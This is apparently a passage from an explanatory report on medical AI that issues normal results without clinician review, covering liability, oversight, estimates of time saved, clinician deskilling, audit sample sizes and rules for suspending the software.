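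Even if a developer accepts liability for its software's performance, this may not help every patient whose disease the software misses. The FDA authorised IDx-DR knowing that it had missed one in eight participants with more than mild disease. Saenz and colleagues describe holding a developer liable for negligence in designing or testing the software, or for breach of contract if it performs worse than agreed. A patient whose disease is among the expected misses might be unable to show negligence or breach, and no doctor will have made a mistake.

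Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and the company says this holds the software to the same legal standards as a doctor. But insurance can pay a claim only once someone has established who is liable. TechTarget reports that Stanford law and health policy professor Michelle Mello finds the Utah contract unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone.

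Jia and colleagues say that an AI-only pathway could shield frontline clinicians from liability, but they acknowledge that it could expose the clinicians who audit closed cases for the company. An auditor who re-reads a slide can judge it as well as any other pathologist. But an auditor who reads a random 10% of closed cases will never see about nine in ten of the misses. Blaming the auditor for those would recreate the liability sink inside the company.

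Hospitals also take on more of the risk, because they supply the information used to route each case. Suppose a patient with graft versus host disease gets a false normal report from COBIx because the hospital's records don't mention a transplant. The manufacturer could say that it had excluded transplant patients and that the hospital broke the rule. Every condition in the delegation criteria makes the pathway safer, but it also adds a possible dispute between the hospital and the manufacturer. Saenz and colleagues note that developers may negotiate a cap on what they owe the hospital, or require the hospital to cover losses that its own staff cause.

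The doctor who ordered the biopsy may be in the weakest position. A gastroenterologist who receives an automatic normal report can't assess the slide, yet a court might ask why they stopped investigating a patient who was still ill. At present, they can call the pathologist who signed the report. If the AI reports alone, the pathologist isn't blamed for a case they never saw, but the gastroenterologist could be held liable for the AI's errors instead, unless they can easily get a pathologist to review the slide.

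### What pathologist oversight could mean

The Digital Pathology Association, a professional body, published recommendations on AI in 2026. Their lead author, Nathan Silberman, said in an interview with Allerton (2026), *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, that pathologist oversight must remain central and that AI should support pathologists' judgement without replacing it. Silberman is not an official spokesperson for the association.

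Much of the guidance concerns scanners. AI can lose accuracy on images from a different scanner from the one used in its training, and Allerton writes that many hospitals use AI tools without checking that they have been validated for the hospital's own scanners. The guidance therefore recommends that laboratories validate the scanner and the AI separately, and demand evidence in proportion to the risk. On the AI-only pathway, no reader checks each case, so a drop in accuracy could go unnoticed. The FDA dealt with the same problem for IDx-DR by specifying which camera to use with it.

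If oversight means that a pathologist reads every slide, the association's position rules out automatic normal reports. But pathologists could also oversee the software by approving the scanner, setting the threshold, reading a sample of closed cases and stopping the software when misses exceed an agreed rate. They would then control the system without being nominally responsible for each answer. Supporters of delegation can add that reading every slide is an imperfect safeguard and takes time from patients whose slides are abnormal.

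This version of oversight works only if the laboratory knows roughly how often the software misses disease and samples enough closed cases to notice if that rate changes. As of June 2026, the COBIx study had posted no results, so a laboratory could not yet show that it meets these conditions for bowel biopsies.

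## What the cases share, and how much clinician time they save

Of seven medical systems that decide some cases alone, or are meant to, six mainly close cases in which they find nothing wrong.

| System | What it may close alone | What bars a case | Who set the threshold | Share closed | Best evidence on misses | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBIx (bowel biopsies) | Normal samples after a normal endoscopy | Poor image, transplant, abnormal endoscopy | Study team | 13–32% of slides (IGUANA, a related program) | IGUANA: 1% of abnormal slides, by choice of threshold | Study completed, no results posted by June |
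| AutoPap/FocalPoint (cervical smears) | Lowest-ranked smears | High-risk patient, unreadable slide | FDA, as a 25% limit | 22% | 10 of 321 serious cases | Still listed for sale, use of filing unclear |
| ChestLink (chest X-rays) | Normal X-rays | Child, patient not upright | Manufacturer | 8% in Danish hospitals, 18% in Finnish health centres | 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays | On sale in Europe |
| AITIC trial (mammograms) | Scores of 1 to 7 out of 10 | Higher score | Trial team | 64% | 11 of the 198 cancers found by double reading | Trial only |
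| DERM (skin lesions) | Benign lesions | Unsuitable lesion or image, black or brown skin, no consent | Manufacturer | 25–31% of patients | 4 cancers in 311 proposed discharges | In 25 NHS trusts, regional rollout announced |
| IDx-DR (diabetic eye disease) | Negative results | Known retinopathy, unusable image | Manufacturer, reviewed by FDA | 68% of trial participants | 25 of 198 people with disease | Authorised in the US since 2018 |
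| Doctronic (prescriptions) | Renewals of 191 drugs | Controlled drug, new or changed treatment | Company, under a state agreement | 72% recommended | Neither physician approved 3% of these | Physicians still review every renewal |

### Why most systems close only normal cases

A patient with an abnormal result still needs a clinician, for example to remove a polyp or plan treatment. If software also issued abnormal reports, it would save only the time clinicians spend reading those cases, and a wrong report could lead to needless surgery. A normal result often ends the patient's care, so software can save more clinician time by issuing normal reports.

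In most of the exceptions, a person is still involved after the software decides. Patients with a positive IDx-DR result go on to an eye specialist, and Doctronic renewals go on to a pharmacist. CoDoC also lets software diagnose cancer, but so far only in simulations.

The rules that bar the software from deciding a case alone often concern information it doesn't have or patient groups for which evidence on its performance is lacking. AITIC, by contrast, relied almost entirely on the software's score. Manufacturers or study teams usually choose the threshold, although hospitals and patients bear the consequences of a miss. AutoPap is unusual because a regulator limited how many cases it could close.

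### From cases removed to time saved

The share of cases removed is not the share of time saved. The calculation also needs the reading time of the removed cases:

time saved = share of cases removed × (average time for a removed case ÷ average time for all cases)

If software removes 32% of slides, and each of those slides takes half the average time to read, it saves 16% of reading time. The figure of one half is only an illustration, and a laboratory would have to time its own pathologists. In the PRAIM breast screening study, examinations that the software had tagged as normal took 77% of the average reading time, so leaving that 59% of examinations unread would save about 46% of reading time.

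Extra work for pathologists reduces the saving. Suppose a quarter of the 32% go back to a pathologist because of the endoscopy report or medical history, and pathologists audit a tenth of the rest. Suppose they also spend 10% longer on each healthy slide that the software flags as abnormal, because they look for whatever triggered the flag.

| Step | Reading time saved |
|---|---|
| Software closes 32% of slides | 16.0% |
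| A quarter of these go back to a pathologist | 12.0% |
| Pathologists audit a tenth of the rest | 10.8% |
| False alarms slow the reading of healthy slides | 9.5% |

Laboratory staff must also scan every slide, including those that a pathologist will read. Scanning takes little of the pathologists' time, but it is a large new task for a laboratory that still works from glass slides.

Counting slides also overstates how much work the software saves, because a pathologist reads the whole case if the software leaves even one slide uncleared. Graham and colleagues found that IGUANA cleared about 54% of normal slides. If it cleared each slide independently, it would clear every slide for only 16% of healthy patients with three slides. Slides from one patient tend to look alike, so the real share is probably higher.

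Manufacturers' estimates also have to be converted from cases to minutes. Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting. Even where it does, radiologists will save a smaller share of their reporting time if those X-rays are the quick ones.

### A randomised trial in Bangladesh

The best direct test of saved time is a trial at an eye service in Bangladesh, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023). On each of the trial's 105 clinic days, FDA-authorised AI software checked for diabetic eye disease in people with diabetes who had no symptoms and were not known to have the disease. On 51 randomly assigned days, those with a negative result went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, everyone saw one.

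On AI days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour, about 40% more than the 1.14 on other days. Across all patients, the rate rose by about a fifth, from 3.36 to 4.05. Judging by the totals, specialists examined about 1.12 people with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day, and the difference came from 331 patients whose visits the software completed alone.

Those 331 were only 11% of patients on AI days. Removing 11% of visits of average length would raise output by about 12%, so the larger rise may mean that eye checks for diabetes took longer than the average visit, though it could also be partly chance. The time ratio in the formula can therefore exceed 1, and a hospital should not assume that the cases software closes are always quick.

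Abramoff and colleagues also report that complexity-adjusted productivity rose by a factor of 2.65. Multiplying 1.12 visits an hour by the average complexity score of participants who still saw a specialist reproduces this figure. The score was 2.80 on AI days and 1.06 on other days. The increase is therefore mainly due to simple cases no longer reaching specialists, and it doesn't show that specialists did 2.65 times as much work.

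The setting favoured the software because far more patients wanted care than the clinic could see, so another patient immediately took each free place. In a clinic with booked appointments, a specialist may have a gap in the day unless staff book more patients. The trial had only three specialists, and its lead author founded the company that makes IDx-DR. Specialists did not know which days were AI days, although they might have guessed from a run of difficult patients.

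Software can also be useful when patients were not getting a test, even though it saves no specialist time in those cases. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which an autonomous eye test raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%.

### What the saving is compared with

DERM's estimated savings depend heavily on how a hospital assessed patients before using it. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) equates the estimated saving of 2,851 hours at the two hospital sites with a 62% gain in capacity. That estimate assumes that clinicians would otherwise see all 8,391 patients face to face. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI* models face-to-face care at 20 minutes per case and remote assessment of photographs at 10 minutes.

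Dermatologists would save roughly 350 to 430 hours if they didn't have to review photographs of 25–31% of those patients, at 10 minutes per patient. Fewer follow-up appointments would add to this saving, but the total would probably stay well below 2,851 hours.

The time saved by the rollout in South East England also depends on what the software replaces. Skin Analytics (2026) equates 13,500 consultant hours with 27,000 appointments, or 30 minutes for each. If the software instead replaced 27,000 remote assessments of 10 minutes each, it would free 4,500 hours. *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) reports estimated savings of £86 per case and a return of £2.30 for every £1 invested. Before using those figures in its budget, a hospital would need to know which existing service the software was compared with.

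### What remains for people to read

When software removes mostly normal cases, disease becomes more common among the rest. In the colon example, IGUANA would close 317 of 1,000 slides. Of the 683 left, 416 are abnormal, so the abnormal share rises from 42% to about 61%. With the average UK mix, it rises from 65.5% to about 80%. Among the examinations that radiologists still read in AITIC, the share with a known cancer rose from 0.8% to 2.1%.

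The remaining slides also take longer to read on average. If software removes 32% of slides but only 16% of reading time, the other 68% take 84% of the original time, about 24% more per slide than the previous average. A manager who still expected each pathologist to read the same number of slides an hour would be asking them to rush the harder cases.

The new mix could also affect how people judge a doubtful slide. Suppose a faint change is equally common in healthy and diseased tissue, so it isn't evidence either way. A slide with that change has a 42% chance of being abnormal before sorting and a 61% chance afterwards. A pathologist who senses this will call more doubtful slides abnormal, which is reasonable for that caseload but would lead to too many diagnoses when the software is offline and unsorted slides return.

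Jia and colleagues warn of this kind of overdiagnosis but do not measure it. Readers can also err in the other direction. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more treatments after the AI deferred. A laboratory could compare pathologists' diagnoses on the same test slides before and after it introduces the software.

Trainees in the colon example would still see normal slides, which make up 39% of those remaining, but only the ones the software could not confidently clear. A trainee who rarely sees plainly healthy tissue may struggle to learn how much it varies. The laboratory could keep a random set of closed slides for teaching, though this would take some of the supervisors' time.

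### Do clinicians lose skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Four centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after it was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

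Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). They found advanced adenomas at almost the same rate, 0.062 per colonoscopy in the earlier group and 0.063 in the later one.

The comparison was not randomized, so something else may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors tired or hurried. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience would lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they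 find.

The two groups of patients also differed, but the difference in sex cannot explain the fall in detection. Women made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one. Because men were more likely to have adenomas, this change alone would have raised detection.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

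| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did measurably better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. However, the uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. It might also matter that the software was gone by the final phase in Norway, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days and may have come to expect its help.

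Training with AI may even be useful. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, found direct evidence about skill after exposure to medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. All three colonoscopy studies examined the joint pathway, where doctors might come to rely on the software's marks. On the AI-only pathway, pathologists would lose practice with one kind of slide. Because the mechanisms differ, the colonoscopy results are weak evidence about what would happen to pathologists' skill, but they are still a reason to measure it.

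### How many closed cases to audit

Once nobody reads the cases the software closes, a laboratory can audit a random sample of them to check whether the software has got worse. Suppose the software normally misses an abnormality in 0.5% of the cases it closes, and the laboratory wants to detect a doubling to 1%. It sets the alarm at a number of misses that would be reached less than 5% of the time at the usual rate.

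| Closed cases audited | Misses expected at 0.5% | Misses that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 4 | 14% |
| 600 | 3 | 7 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 54% |
| 1,800 | 9 | 15 | 79% |
| 3,000 | 15 | 23 | 92% |

Auditing about 1,800 cases therefore gives a four-in-five chance of noticing that the rate of missed disease has doubled. A laboratory that closes 200 cases a week and audits 10% of them would need 90 weeks to audit that many. In that time it would close 18,000 cases, and a doubled rate would mean about 90 extra patients with a missed disease. Auditing every case would take nine weeks but would save no reading time during that period. A sensible compromise might be to audit heavily at first and after each major change, and less at other times.

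These figures assume that the auditor finds every miss. An auditor who catches only 80% of them would need about 2,250 cases for the same chance of an alarm. Auditors may also look less carefully if they know that the software has cleared every slide they review. Mixing unmarked audit slides into their ordinary work would reduce that problem.

The table also applies only if the laboratory counts the misses once, at the end. If staff check the running total every week and stop as soon as it looks high, they will get more false alarms, so they need a stricter limit for the early checks.

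### Later diagnoses and small groups

Researchers can use hospital records to find misses among all closed cases, including those that nobody audits. Southampton Clinical Trials Unit plans to do this in the REAL-DERM study. The researchers will analyse the records in a secure NHS system without asking each patient for consent, although patients can use the national opt-out.

This method works best for diseases that eventually bring patients back, such as melanoma. It is slower than an audit and may never reveal microscopic colitis in someone who lives with diarrhoea and has no second biopsy. Patients who move or seek private treatment may also drop out of the records. A hospital therefore needs both methods, because an audit can find a disease before it causes harm, and later diagnoses can reveal errors that an auditor would repeat.

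A random audit includes too few people from small groups to support many conclusions about them, so it makes more sense to review every closed case from those groups. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* reports that the extra review for black or brown skin typically affects 2–4% of patients, so reviewing every case from a small group need not use up much of the clinician time saved.

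### When to suspend the AI-only pathway

Staff can spot some problems without reading any images, by tracking the share of cases the software closes alone. *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* describes a ChestLink page with daily summaries of the cases it has reported alone. If a laboratory receives 1,000 slides a week and the software usually closes 32%, chance will normally move that share by no more than about 3 percentage points. A jump to 40% would suggest a new stain, a scanner fault or a different mix of patients. A steady share doesn't prove that the software is safe, because it could close the same number of slides but choose them less well.

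The laboratory should decide in advance what each sign will lead to. For the bowel biopsy example, the rules might be:

- If an audit of 1,800 closed cases finds 15 or more misses, every case goes to a pathologist until staff find the cause.
- If the share closed changes sharply within a week, the AI-only pathway stops while staff check the scanner, the stain and the caseload.
- If a cancer is missed, staff look for a feature that would have identified the patient beforehand, such as a symptom or an earlier diagnosis, and consider adding it to the delegation criteria.
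- If the manufacturer updates the software, staff rerun it on stored slides with known diagnoses before using it on patients, then restart the audit count.

The laboratory should review its delegation criteria after any update, and stored slides also make that review faster. If the old version missed 10 of 1,000 abnormal slides and the new one misses 25, the laboratory can find out without waiting for new patients. The new version may also fix a weakness that led to one of the vetoes, and the laboratory could then test whether it still needs that veto.

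Suspending the software works only if people can take the cases back. In the worked example, pathologists would have to find, perhaps overnight, the 9.5% of reading time that the software had saved. A hospital that had already cut posts by that amount would face a backlog, so it would be under pressure to keep the software running. It would be safer to use the saved time for work that can wait, at least until the audits have covered enough cases.
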